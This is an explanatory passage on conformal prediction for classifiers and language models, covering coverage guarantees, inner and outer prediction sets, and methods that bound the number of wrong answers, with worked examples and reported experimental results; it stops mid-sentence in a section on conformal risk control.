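# Conformal prediction sets with a limit on wrong answers, and their use for language models

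## Prediction sets, and why they fill up with wrong answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that makes a predictive model return a prediction set, which holds every candidate answer that still looks plausible, instead of a single answer. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time, and the technique guarantees that rate. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998. Because the technique assumes nothing about how the model works inside, it is attractive for neural networks, which are hard to analyse directly. More recently it has become attractive for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by giving each possible continuation a probability.

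The guarantee doesn't limit how many wrong answers a set includes along with the right one, so a set that lists every possible answer satisfies it. Since about 2021, researchers have therefore worked on guarantees that few of the returned answers are wrong. The newer methods reuse most of the older method's techniques, which are easiest to learn in their original form.

### Scores, calibration and exchangeability

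Most models assign each candidate answer a number that looks like a probability, but taking that number at face value is risky. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download, on medical exam questions. The model gave its preferred option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions, but was right on only 65.6% of those.

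Conformal prediction works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. It treats them as rough scores for plausibility and uses a calibration set, a group of questions with known right answers, to work out how low a right answer can score. The model must not have trained on these questions.

Conformal prediction uses a nonconformity score, a function s(x, y) that is higher the less plausible candidate y looks as an answer to question x. The simplest choice is one minus the model's probability for y, so a candidate with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. Another common choice adds up the candidates' probabilities, from the most probable candidate down to and including y. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends this second score when sets built with the first miss the right answer too often on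 hard groups of questions and too rarely on easy ones.

The method assumes only that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Roughly, if someone shuffled the new question in among the old ones, you couldn't tell which one was new. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though each draw affects the next. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an exchangeable example that fits neither description. It has two values, each 0 or 1, where the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each and (0,0) and (1,1) have 1/8 each. Knowing the first value helps to guess the second, but swapping them changes none of the probabilities. The assumption fails if, for instance, the calibration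 questions are all about anatomy and the new ones are about surgery.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and others. The name comes from splitting the labelled data into a part for training and a part for calibration. The user picks an error level α, for example 0.1 for a coverage of 90%, coverage being the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. Then:

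1. Train the model on the training part and fix the score function s. Neither changes after this.
2. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the score of its right answer. Call these scores s₁, …, sₙ.
3. Sort them and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question x, return every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

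With 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the product is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so k is 451. Suppose the 451st smallest score is 0.84. With the simple score, the prediction set for any new question holds every candidate to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.16. The set has one member if the model puts 0.95 on one answer, and three if it spreads its probability over four answers as 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.

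The proof relies on ranks. Let s* be the score of the new question's right answer, which the user cannot see. By step 4, the set contains the right answer exactly when s* ≤ q. The questions are exchangeable and one fixed function scores them all, so the n + 1 scores s₁, …, sₙ, s* are also exchangeable. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. Then s* is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).

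If the rank of s* is k or less, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it lies below the k-th smallest of them, which is q. If its rank is above k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and it exceeds q. Coverage is therefore the probability of a rank of at most k:

P(right answer in the set) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when scores are tied, the equals sign becomes "at least", so ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to coverage, so with 500 calibration questions coverage is between 90% and 90.2%. This coverage is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, and is not guaranteed for any one question.

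The formula uses n + 1 because the new question is ranked along with the n calibration questions. With only eight calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite and the method returns every candidate, which is the only way to guarantee the required coverage with so few calibration questions. Calibration questions are kept separate from the training data because a model that had trained on them would tend to give their right answers higher probabilities than it gives to right answers it hasn't seen. The calibration scores would then be too low and the threshold too strict, and the new question would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration questions. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside, but it retrains the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is impractical for a model as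 large as a language model.

### Questions with several right answers, one, or none

So far each question has had one right answer, but many real questions have several. A moderator may need several tags for the kinds of abuse in a post, and a librarian may need to file a biomedical paper under several topics. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected 1,604 "select all that apply" questions from fields such as law, news and biomedicine. Each question has at least two right answers, and the average is 3.55. They argue that the usual multiple-choice tests, with one right option per question, don't measure the ability to answer such questions. One of the models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, found only 61% of the right options, although about 90% of the options it selected were right.

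A question can also have no right answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a program must pick out the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. In the test data, 20.2% of the sentences contain no such name.

When a question has several right answers, coverage can mean that the prediction set contains at least one of them or all of them, which are very different requirements. If there is no right answer, there is nothing to cover. Fisch and colleagues therefore describe a prediction set by both the wrong answers it contains and the right answers it finds. Let Z be the set of right answers to a question, possibly empty, and C the prediction set. Vertical bars below denote the number of members in a set.

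- The number of false positives, FP, is the number of wrong answers in the set: |C \ Z|.
- Recall is the share of the right answers that the set contains: |C ∩ Z| / max(|Z|, 1). The maximum avoids a division by zero, and recall counts as 0 when there is no right answer to find.

A third measure, the false discovery proportion (FDP), comes from multiple testing. It is the share of returned answers that are wrong, |C \ Z| / max(|C|, 1), so an empty set has an FDP of 0. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over questions.

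The question "Which countries border Austria?" has eight right answers. Suppose a model ranks its candidates, most plausible first, as Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Slovakia, Czech Republic, Poland, Liechtenstein. Croatia is wrong because Slovenia separates it from Austria, and Poland is wrong because the Czech Republic and Slovakia do. The number of right and wrong answers a reader gets depends on where the list stops.

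| Countries returned | FP | FDP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/8 |
| Top 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Top 10 | 2 | 1/5 | 1 |

Germany alone is enough if the set needs only one right answer. To include every right answer, the set must extend down the list to Liechtenstein, the right answer the model ranks lowest, and it then also includes the wrong answers Croatia and Poland. As the set extends down the list, recall and the number of wrong answers never decrease, but the share of wrong answers can rise or fall. It rises from 0 to 1/6 when Croatia is added, then falls to 1/8 once Slovakia and the Czech Republic are added.

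### Why the sets fill up

The calibration stage of split conformal prediction sets the threshold using only the scores of right answers. A candidate stays in the set unless it scores higher than right answers usually do.

This is equivalent to running a hypothesis test on each candidate y. The p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y), all divided by n + 1. It measures how ordinary the candidate would look if it were right, and the prediction set contains exactly the candidates whose p-value exceeds α. A candidate therefore stays in the set unless there is enough evidence against it. When a model cannot tell right from wrong on a hard question, its scores provide little such evidence, so the wrong answers stay in the set.

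The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the method returns a random selection of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the target. For four-option questions at 90% coverage, the set contains 3.6 of the options on average.

Mariya's experiment, from November 2026, shows how close real models can come to this. It tested Qwen and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model built for Arabic, on 2,816 English questions with four options each and 4,927 Arabic questions with four to six. Every question had a single right answer. Each run used a random quarter of the questions for calibration, a random half for testing, and the remaining quarter to fit a temperature, a single number that softens overconfident probabilities. All runs used the simple score of one minus the probability. Mariya averaged the results of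 100 runs for each of the 24 combinations of model, language, raw or softened probabilities, and target (80%, 90% or 95%).

Coverage landed within 0.006 of the target in all 24. The sets themselves were another matter. These are the results at 90% coverage with softened probabilities:

| Model and language | Accuracy of the model's first choice | Share of the options in the average set | Sets holding every option | Wrong options per set |
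|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 55% | 2.5 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 67% | 2.8 |

The last column is the average set size minus the coverage, both taken from the published figures. This gives the average number of wrong options because each question has one right answer. Even in the best case, Qwen in English, nearly two of every three returned options were wrong. In the worst case, the sets were barely smaller than noise would have produced, and for two questions in three they included every option. A reader learns nothing about the answer from a set that includes every option, even though the guarantee still holds.

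Softening the probabilities removed between 82% and 93% of the models' overconfidence, by the standard measure, but barely changed the average set size (for Qwen in English, it was 2.51 options before and after). The sets were large because the models could not separate right options from wrong ones well enough, which rescaling the probabilities cannot fix. Lowering the coverage target helps somewhat. At 95% coverage, Qwen's English sets held 74% of the options, and 45% of the sets contained every option. At 80% coverage, these figures fell to 46% and 4%.

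The comparison between languages is weak evidence about the effect of language, since the two collections differ in subject, level and number of options, and Mariya declines to attribute the difference to language. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would return smaller sets on these questions, but would presumably have the same problem on questions that were hard for it.

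Prediction sets can hold far more wrong answers when the model chooses among more candidates than an exam question offers. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the choice of the next token, the word or word fragment with which a language model continues a text. Their small model, Gemma-2B, chooses among 256,000 tokens. At a target of 90%, coverage was 91.2% and the average set held 847 tokens. They used the score that adds up probabilities, and reaching the threshold took hundreds of tokens with tiny probabilities. They reduced the average to 4.3 tokens, with coverage at 89.7%, by discarding tokens that hardly ever occur and sharpening the remaining probabilities.

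### What one can bound instead

Better models and better scores reduce the number of wrong answers, but Fisch and colleagues point out that they do not reduce it to a level the user can specify. To meet a limit the user sets, the calibration step has to control wrong answers directly. There are three natural ways to state this limit.

There are three ways to limit wrong answers. The first is to bound the chance of any wrong answer, P(FP ≥ 1) ≤ α. The second is to bound the number of wrong answers, either on average, E[FP] ≤ k, or with high probability, P(FP ≤ k) ≥ 1 − δ, where the user chooses k and the small failure probability δ. This suits a chemist who must pay for a laboratory test of every molecule a program proposes and can afford only so many failures. The third is to keep the average share of wrong answers, E[FDP], below a chosen level, which lets a longer list contain more mistakes.

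An empty set meets all three limits, just as a complete list meets any coverage requirement. A useful method must therefore also recover as many right answers as its limit permits. If the limits applied to the Austria question alone, allowing no wrong answers would end the list at Slovenia, with five of the eight neighbours found. Allowing one wrong answer would extend the list to the Czech Republic and add two more neighbours. Only the limit of one fifth on the share of wrong answers would let the list reach Liechtenstein.

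## Inner and outer sets: allowing no wrong answer at all

The strictest limit on wrong answers allows none, and meeting it takes only a small change to split conformal prediction. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2021), in *Knowing what You Know*, developed such a method for multi-label classification, in which a model decides which labels from a fixed list apply to an input, such as the objects visible in a photograph. Their method returns two sets for each input. The inner set should contain only right labels, and the outer set should contain all of them. If Z is again the set of right answers and ⊆ means "lies inside", the guarantee is

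P(inner set ⊆ Z ⊆ outer set) ≥ 1 − α.

A reader can treat labels in the inner set as present, labels outside the outer set as absent, and the rest as undecided. The two sets are more useful when fewer labels are undecided.

### Calibrating on the most plausible wrong answer

Split conformal prediction calibrates on the scores of right answers, but an inner set needs the scores of wrong ones. *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation* (Davenport, 2024) gives a version that builds the inner set alone. This version is easiest to follow using the model's probability for each answer, which is higher for more plausible answers, whereas a nonconformity score is lower. A multi-label model gives each answer its own probability of being right, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

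1. For each of the n calibration questions, find the wrong answer with the highest probability and record that probability. Call these values w₁, …, wₙ.
2. Sort them and take the r-th smallest as the threshold t, where r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the same rank as in split conformal prediction.
3. For a new question, return every candidate with a probability above t.

Let w* be the highest probability of any wrong answer to the new question. By the same ranking argument as before, w* ≤ t with probability at least 1 − α. The set contains every answer whose probability is above t, so it has no wrong answers exactly when w* ≤ t. Without ties, the chance of this is again only slightly above 1 − α. With too few calibration questions, the threshold is still infinite, but the method now returns an empty set instead of every answer.

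Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the countries that border Austria:

| Candidate | Probability | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.99 | yes |
| Italy | 0.98 | yes |
| Switzerland | 0.97 | yes |
| Hungary | 0.95 | yes |
| Slovenia | 0.93 | yes |
| Croatia | 0.88 | no |
| Slovakia | 0.85 | yes |
| Czech Republic | 0.82 | yes |
| Poland | 0.40 | no |
| Liechtenstein | 0.35 | yes |

With 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1, r is again 451, so the threshold is the 50th highest of the recorded values. If that value is 0.90, the inner set is Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Hungary and Slovenia, all of which are correct. At a threshold of 0.86, the set would also include Croatia, which is wrong. Only Croatia's probability matters for whether the set is error-free, because any threshold that excludes Croatia also excludes Poland. Excluding Croatia also excludes two correct answers,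 Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which the model ranks just below it.

### Sharing the error allowance between two sets

To build the outer set, the method records the probability of the least plausible right answer to each calibration question, then picks a threshold low enough to include that answer for a share 1 − α of questions. This is ordinary conformal prediction with coverage defined as containing all the right answers.

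A user who wants both guarantees at once fails if the inner set contains a wrong answer or the outer set misses a right one. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the user can build the sets separately at levels α₁ and α₂ that add up to α. The two levels need not be equal. Davenport worked with images of polyps, where each pixel is a label that counts as right if it belongs to the polyp. Finding where a polyp ends was harder than finding pixels that surely belong to it, so for a joint guarantee of 90% Davenport set the level at 0.08 for the outer set and 0.02 for the inner set.

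Cauchois and colleagues calibrate the two sets together. On separate data they first fit an inner and an outer threshold, each aimed at an error of α/2. These thresholds vary with the question, so that hard questions can get different ones from easy questions. For each calibration question, they then compute how far the two thresholds would have to move apart for both sets to be correct:

S = max(highest wrong probability − inner threshold, outer threshold − lowest right probability).

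A negative S means the original thresholds were more cautious than that example required. The method adds the r-th smallest S to the inner threshold and subtracts it from the outer one. The guarantee holds however badly the original thresholds were fitted.

For Austria, suppose the fitted thresholds are 0.94 and 0.36. Croatia is safely below the first, but Liechtenstein, at 0.35, is just below the second. If the correction is 0.02, the thresholds become 0.96 and 0.34. The inner set shrinks to Germany, Italy and Switzerland, while the outer set holds all ten candidates, leaving seven undecided. The inner set built on its own had five members, so here the joint guarantee removes two right answers from it.

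It is unclear how much the varying thresholds help. When Fisch and colleagues compared their method with this one, they used fixed thresholds, because preliminary trials had shown no significant difference in average results.

The choice of score matters more in Davenport's experiment, which used 1,798 polyp images and an existing neural network. Davenport set aside 298 images for choosing scores, split the other 1,500 at random into 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the split 1,000 times. Average coverage was at or above the target for both kinds of set. The network's own scores gave tight inner sets but very large outer ones, because the scores fell near the edge of a polyp and rose again further away. Scoring each pixel by its distance from the predicted edge gave much tighter outer sets. A score that identifies sure answers well may therefore be poor at ruling answers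 out.

### Labels that depend on each other

The method so far looks at each label's probability separately, so it ignores which labels tend to appear together. Chairs often appear with tables, for example, so a clearly visible table makes it more likely that a blurred object is a chair. To use such links, Cauchois and colleagues score whole combinations of labels. Calibration gives a threshold, and the combinations that pass it form an ordinary prediction set, which contains the true combination with probability at least 1 − α. The inner set consists of the labels that appear in every passing combination, and the outer set consists of those that appear in at least one. Whenever the true combination passes, it includes every label in the inner set and no label outside the outer set.

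Checking every combination of labels is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each extra label and exceeds a million for 20 labels. The method avoids listing them all by restricting the form of the score. It connects the labels in a tree, a network without loops, and adds up one term for each label and one for each connected pair. A standard algorithm can then find, for every label, the best-scoring combination that leaves it out, in time proportional to the number of labels. If even that combination fails the threshold, every passing combination includes the label, so it belongs in the inner set. If the best-scoring combination that includes the label fails, the label can be left out of the outer set.

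The method estimates how much the labels in each pair reveal about each other beyond what the input shows, then chooses the tree whose connections have the highest total. This tree may not match the true dependence between labels, but a poor tree only makes the sets less informative and does not affect the guarantee.

An inner and an outer set lose information when labels exclude each other. Suppose the passing combinations for a photograph are "cat only" and "dog only". No label appears in both, so the inner set is empty and the outer set is {cat, dog}. Together, these sets also allow "both" and "neither". The paper proposes picking two labels that rarely occur together and building a separate inner and outer set for each combination of those labels being present or absent. In this example, that restores the original two possibilities.

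They tested the methods on simulated data with five labels and 200,000 data points, and on PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection with 20 kinds of object. They mainly wanted to know whether coverage was even, since the guarantee holds only on average. No method can guarantee coverage for every input separately without strong assumptions or uselessly loose thresholds. They therefore looked for the group of inputs with the worst coverage, where each group consists of the inputs whose weighted sum of features falls between two values and must hold at least a set share of the data. The results were consistent with their expectation that coverage would stay close to the target across such groups.

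### Testing each label, or every combination

A simpler approach is to run a separate conformal test for each label, but the errors add up. If each of K labels has an error chance of α, the chance of at least one error may be as high as Kα. With 20 labels and α = 0.1, that bound is 2, which guarantees nothing. The usual correction is to test each label at α/K, here 0.005, but a conformal threshold at that level needs at least 199 calibration questions to be finite. The inner set needs only nine at α = 0.1, because it ranks one number per question, however many labels there are. Using that number also accounts for dependence between labels. If a model tends to overrate several wrong labels on the same questions, the highest of their scores exceeds the threshold on few more questions than any one of them would.

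Scoring every combination of labels is the other extreme. It takes full account of dependence, but *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (2024) notes that it becomes intractable as the number of labels grows. Tyagi and Guo (2024), in *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty*, reduce the work with a different kind of tree, whose branches are groups of label combinations. They put combinations that differ in few labels close together, then test from the top down whether each group could contain the true combination. Rejecting a group removes everything below it. Exactly one group in each layer contains the true combination, so the total chance of wrongly removing it is at most the sum of the layers' error levels. The remaining combinations form the prediction set.

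Tyagi and Guo compared the tree method with the two simpler approaches on simulated data with five labels, photographs of scenes with six, and yeast genes with 14, averaging the results over 50 runs. All the methods reached their coverage targets. Separate tests gave larger sets than the tree method on the simulated data and the scenes. The tree method had little or no advantage over scoring all the combinations that occurred in the data, except when the prediction set also had to allow for combinations that never occurred. Only 16 of the 16,384 possible combinations occurred in the yeast data, and the alternative was to add all the unseen ones to every prediction set. Tyagi and Guo gave each unseen combination the p-value of the group above it, so the test could still reject it.

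Their guarantee still concerns coverage, and the list may contain many wrong combinations. A user could turn the list into an inner set by keeping only the labels that appear in every combination.

### The count limit at zero

The inner-set guarantee is a special case of a limit on the number of wrong answers. Fisch and colleagues call a method (k, δ)-FP valid if its sets contain at most k wrong answers (false positives, FP) with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 0, the condition is P(FP = 0) ≥ 1 − δ. A set has no wrong answers exactly when it lies inside Z, so this is the inner-set guarantee with α = δ.

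An inner set satisfies every looser count limit, since a set with no wrong answers has at most five. It can also limit the average number of wrong answers. If a question has at most B candidates, the inner set contains no wrong answers with probability at least 1 − α and at most B otherwise, so the average is at most αB. To allow five wrong answers on average among 100 candidates, the user would set α to 0.05. But 95% of the sets would then have to contain no wrong answers, although the user would have accepted five in each. In Fisch and colleagues' tests, inner sets used this way contained far fewer right answers than sets from methods designed to limit the average.

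Even a user who does want flawless sets may get mostly empty ones. If the model ranked Croatia above Germany, the only error-free set it could return for Austria would be the empty one, however sure it was of the other neighbours. Confident mistakes on the calibration questions have a wider effect, because they raise the threshold for every new question. In Fisch and colleagues' terms, a calibration question with one confident wrong answer is as much a failure as one with 50.

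The inner threshold can be very high if a model is often confident in wrong answers. In Mariya's results for Qwen, nearly 24% of all the English exam questions had a wrong option with a probability above 0.99. At α = 0.1, the inner threshold on these raw probabilities would therefore also be above 0.99, and the set would be empty for at least the 31% of questions on which no option scored that high. Gaps in the answer key make this worse, because a right answer missing from the key looks like a confident mistake.

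Long lists of candidates also make a high-scoring wrong answer more likely. Suppose each wrong answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a probability above 0.9. The chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten wrong answers, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The same difficulty arises when a method removes doubtful claims from a long generated answer until no false claims remain.

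Allowing even one wrong answer makes the method much less sensitive to such outliers, because it would then record the second most plausible wrong answer to each calibration question instead of the first. For Austria, that is Poland at 0.40, so any threshold from 0.40 to just below 0.82 would return all the neighbours except Liechtenstein, with Croatia as the only mistake.

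## Limiting the number of wrong answers: the method of Fisch and colleagues

Someone who can tolerate a few wrong answers wants as many right answers as that tolerance allows. Fisch and colleagues state this as a constrained problem. With Z again the set of right answers and C the prediction set, the aim is to

maximise E[ |C ∩ Z| / max(|Z|, 1) ] subject to E[ |C \ Z| ] ≤ k.

The first expression is expected recall, and the second is k-FP validity, which limits the average number of wrong answers per question to k. The user can choose any positive k, including a fraction. For example, k = 0.5 allows an average of one wrong answer for every two questions. A user who finds an average too loose can replace the constraint with (k, δ)-FP validity, which limits the probability of more than k wrong answers to at most δ.

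Only the constraint carries a guarantee. Recall depends on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

### The same limits in multiple testing

Statisticians had studied both constraints long before, for experiments that test many hypotheses at once. A laboratory might test a thousand genes for a link to a disease. The starting assumption for each gene, called the null hypothesis, is that there is no link. A false rejection is a link that the laboratory reports but that doesn't exist. For prediction sets, the null hypothesis for each candidate answer is that it is wrong. Returning the answer means rejecting that hypothesis, so every wrong answer in the set is a false rejection. The tests behind ordinary conformal prediction use the opposite null hypothesis, that the candidate is right, and reject it only when the evidence counts against it.

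The limits correspond as follows, where V is the number of false rejections. *Platform Trials* (2023), on clinical trials that compare several treatments with a shared control group, gives the same definitions side by side.

| Limit on a prediction set | Error rate in multiple testing | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| E[FP] ≤ k | per-family error rate | E[V] |
| P(FP ≥ 1) ≤ α | familywise error rate | P(V ≥ 1) |
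| P(FP ≤ k) ≥ 1 − δ | (k + 1)-familywise error rate | P(V ≥ k + 1) |

The last row has k + 1 because the k-familywise error rate is the chance of k or more false rejections, while a (k, δ)-FP valid set exceeds its limit only when it contains more than k wrong answers.

The optimisation problem also has a precedent. Spjotvoll (1972), in *On the Optimality of Some Multiple Comparison Procedures*, looked for the most powerful tests among those that keep the expected number of false rejections below a constant when every null hypothesis is true. Power, the ability to detect effects that exist, corresponds to recall here.

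Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, give a simple rule for controlling the k-familywise error rate. Given s hypotheses, it rejects each hypothesis whose p-value is at most kα/s. The expected number of false rejections is then at most s × kα/s = kα. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches k with probability at most its mean divided by k, so the chance of k or more false rejections is at most α. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the user wants at most five wrong answers with probability 90%. Then k = 6 and α = 0.1, so the cutoff is 6 × 0.1/100 = 0.006. Allowing no wrong answers at the same probability would require a cutoff of 0.001.

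This rule needs a valid p-value for every candidate and must allow for the worst possible dependence between them. Lehmann and Romano construct a case in which the chance of failure is exactly α, so raising the cutoff would require knowing more about the dependence. Romano and Wolf (2007), in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing*, offer methods whose control holds at least asymptotically, as the amount of data grows. Fisch and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using a collection of earlier questions with known answers, which a single experiment lacks. If a model tends to make its mistakes in clusters, the clusters also appear in these calibration questions, and the method can count them without describing the dependence.

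A limit of one or more wrong answers doesn't by itself give any reason to trust a particular answer in the set. A set of five answers can't contain more than five wrong ones, so a method that returns five random answers to every question satisfies a limit of five. Similarly, *Multiple testing* (2026) points out that anyone who controls the k-familywise error rate can reject k − 1 hypotheses picked at random, whatever the data. Lehmann and Romano call automatic rejection of this kind "a little too optimistic".

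### Ranking, scoring and stopping

The method uses two models, trained on separate questions. One estimates the probability that each candidate is right. The other, which Fisch and colleagues train on a smaller set of questions, estimates how many wrong answers a whole set contains. For a new question x, the steps are:

1. Rank the candidates by their estimated probability of being right and keep the top B. Fisch and colleagues used B = 100 in all their experiments.
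2. Form nested sets S₁, S₂, …, S_B, where S_j holds the j highest-ranked candidates.
3. Give each set a nonconformity score F(x, S_j), which should be higher when the set is likely to contain more wrong answers.
4. Keep the sets that score below a threshold T, which comes from the calibration questions.
5. Return the largest of the sets that remain, or nothing if none does.

The simplest way to score a set is to add up one minus the probability of each member. If the probabilities are accurate, this sum is exactly the expected number of wrong answers, whatever the dependence between the answers. An even cruder score takes the maximum of those values instead, so that only the least probable member counts. Here are both scores for the countries that border Austria, using the same probabilities as for the inner set:

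| Countries in the set | Sum score | Maximum score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Top 6 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Top 8 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Top 9 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Top 10 | 1.88 | 0.65 | 2 |

Using the maximum score is equivalent to applying the same probability cutoff to every candidate, so it ignores how the expected number of wrong answers grows with the length of the list. Suppose a model gives each of ten candidates for another question a probability of 0.8. The maximum score is 0.2 for every set, so a threshold of 0.25 admits all ten, although two of them are probably wrong. The sum score rises by 0.2 with each candidate and reaches 2.0 for the full list.

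The sum also has a weakness when the user wants to limit the chance of exceeding k, because it does not depend on whether the candidates tend to be wrong together. For the ten candidates, the sum is 2.0 whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than five candidates are wrong is less than 1%. If the candidates are always all right or all wrong together, that chance is 20%.

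Fisch and colleagues prefer a score computed with DeepSets, a neural network design for inputs whose order doesn't matter. The network turns the probability of each candidate in the set into a list of numbers, adds the lists, and converts the total into a probability for each possible number of wrong answers. Fisch and colleagues train it on sets whose number of wrong answers is known. For k-FP validity, the score is the expected number of wrong answers under these probabilities. For (k, δ)-FP validity, it is the predicted probability of more than k wrong answers.

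Since the network receives one number per candidate, it needs little training data and works with any model that can supply probabilities. However, it has no access to the answers themselves. For example, a set with two different birth years for the same person must contain at least one wrong answer, but the network can't detect this. Fisch and colleagues leave richer inputs to future work.

The limit holds even if these scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores lower recall. They can also make the limit uneven, with too many wrong answers on some kinds of question and too few on others.

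### Calibrating the threshold

Let FPᵢ(t) be the largest number of wrong answers in any of the sets for calibration question i that score below t, or 0 if no set does. Because the sets are nested, this is simply the number of wrong answers in the set that the method would return at threshold t. For k-FP validity, the threshold is

T_k = sup { t : (B + FP₁(t) + … + FPₙ(t)) / (n + 1) ≤ k }.

Here "sup" means the largest t that satisfies the condition, or infinity if every t does. The condition holds when the sets returned for the n calibration questions contain at most k(n + 1) − B wrong answers in total. The method raises the threshold until one more step would exceed that limit.

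With B = 10, k = 1 and 99 calibration questions, the total may be at most 100 − 10 = 90. Suppose that with the sum score the total is 90 at a threshold of 1.1 and exceeds 90 at any higher threshold. Then T_k = 1.1. For Austria, the top eight countries score 0.63, which is below the threshold, and the top nine score 1.23, which is above it. The method therefore returns the top eight, which are seven of Austria's eight neighbours and one wrong answer, Croatia.

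The threshold can correctly be above k, which is 1 here, even though the sum score estimates the number of wrong answers. Each list stops before its score reaches the threshold, often well before, as Austria's does at 0.63. The average score over questions is therefore below the threshold, and calibration compensates by setting the threshold higher.

For (k, δ)-FP validity, the threshold depends on how many calibration questions stay within the limit:

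T_{k,δ} = sup { t : (number of calibration questions with FPᵢ(t) ≤ k) / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ }.

With k = 1, δ = 0.1 and n = 99, at least 90 of the 99 calibration questions must have at most one wrong answer, and the other nine may have any number. This is another form of the ranking argument in split conformal prediction. For each question, the method records the lowest score of any set that contains more than k wrong answers. The threshold is the 90th largest of those 99 values. With k = 0 and the maximum score, the method is the same as building an inner set.

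Both versions return only empty sets when the calibration set is very small. With eight calibration questions, B = 10 and k = 1, the condition for the average limit requires the total number of wrong answers to be at most 9 − 10 = −1. This is impossible, so no threshold passes and the method returns an empty set for every new question. One more calibration question raises the permitted total to zero. With eight questions and δ = 0.1, the other version fails too, because even if all eight sets stay within the limit, the calculated proportion is only 8/9, or 89%, which is below the required 90%.

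### Why the limit holds

The proof starts from the fact that FPᵢ(t) never falls as t rises. A higher threshold lets through every set that passed before, and perhaps others, so the worst passing set is at least as bad as before. This holds even if the scores are erratic, for example if the network gives the top seven candidates a lower score than the top six.

Now suppose that somebody revealed the right answers to the new question, so that all n + 1 questions had known answers. The ideal threshold would be

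t* = sup { t : (FP₁(t) + … + FPₙ₊₁(t)) / (n + 1) ≤ k }.

The method can't compute t*, because it doesn't know FPₙ₊₁(t). It does know that this number is at most B, since no set has more than B members. Any threshold that satisfies the condition with B in place of the unknown count also satisfies it with the true count. So T_k ≤ t*, and because the count never falls as the threshold rises,

FPₙ₊₁(T_k) ≤ FPₙ₊₁(t*).

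The ideal threshold treats all n + 1 questions alike, and shuffling them wouldn't change it. Take those questions as a collection without any order. Exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be the new one, so the expected value of FPₙ₊₁(t*) is the plain average of the n + 1 counts at t*. By the definition of t*, that average is at most k. Averaging over all the collections that could have occurred gives

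E[FPₙ₊₁(T_k)] ≤ E[FPₙ₊₁(t*)] ≤ k.

A set passes only if its score is strictly below the threshold. The count at t* therefore equals the count at thresholds just below t*, so the condition still holds at t*. If no threshold satisfies the condition for T_k, the method returns an empty set, which has no wrong answers.

The proof for (k, δ)-FP validity is the same, except that it considers whether each question's prediction set contains more than k wrong answers. It assumes that the new question's set does, which is the worst case, so the formula for T_{k,δ} divides by n + 1 but counts successes among only the other n questions.

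Because FPₙ₊₁(t) refers to the worst passing set, the limit covers every passing set at once, so the user may look at them all and choose any one. Fisch and colleagues return the largest because, among nested sets, it always has the highest recall. The user can also delete answers from it without losing the guarantee, since a deletion can't add a wrong answer. For example, a chemist can remove three proposed molecules that she finds too dangerous to handle.

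### Conformal risk control

The argument depends little on the loss being a count of wrong answers. It needs a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens, a known maximum for that loss, and exchangeable questions. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. Fisch and Schuster co-wrote that paper, and their paper on false positives had already relied on an earlier note by three of the other co-authors.

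Let λ be a setting for which higher values are more cautious, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on question i. Assume that Lᵢ never rises as λ rises, never exceeds B, and is at most α at the most cautious setting. (It must also be continuous from the right, which serves the same purpose as the strict inequality above.) Choose

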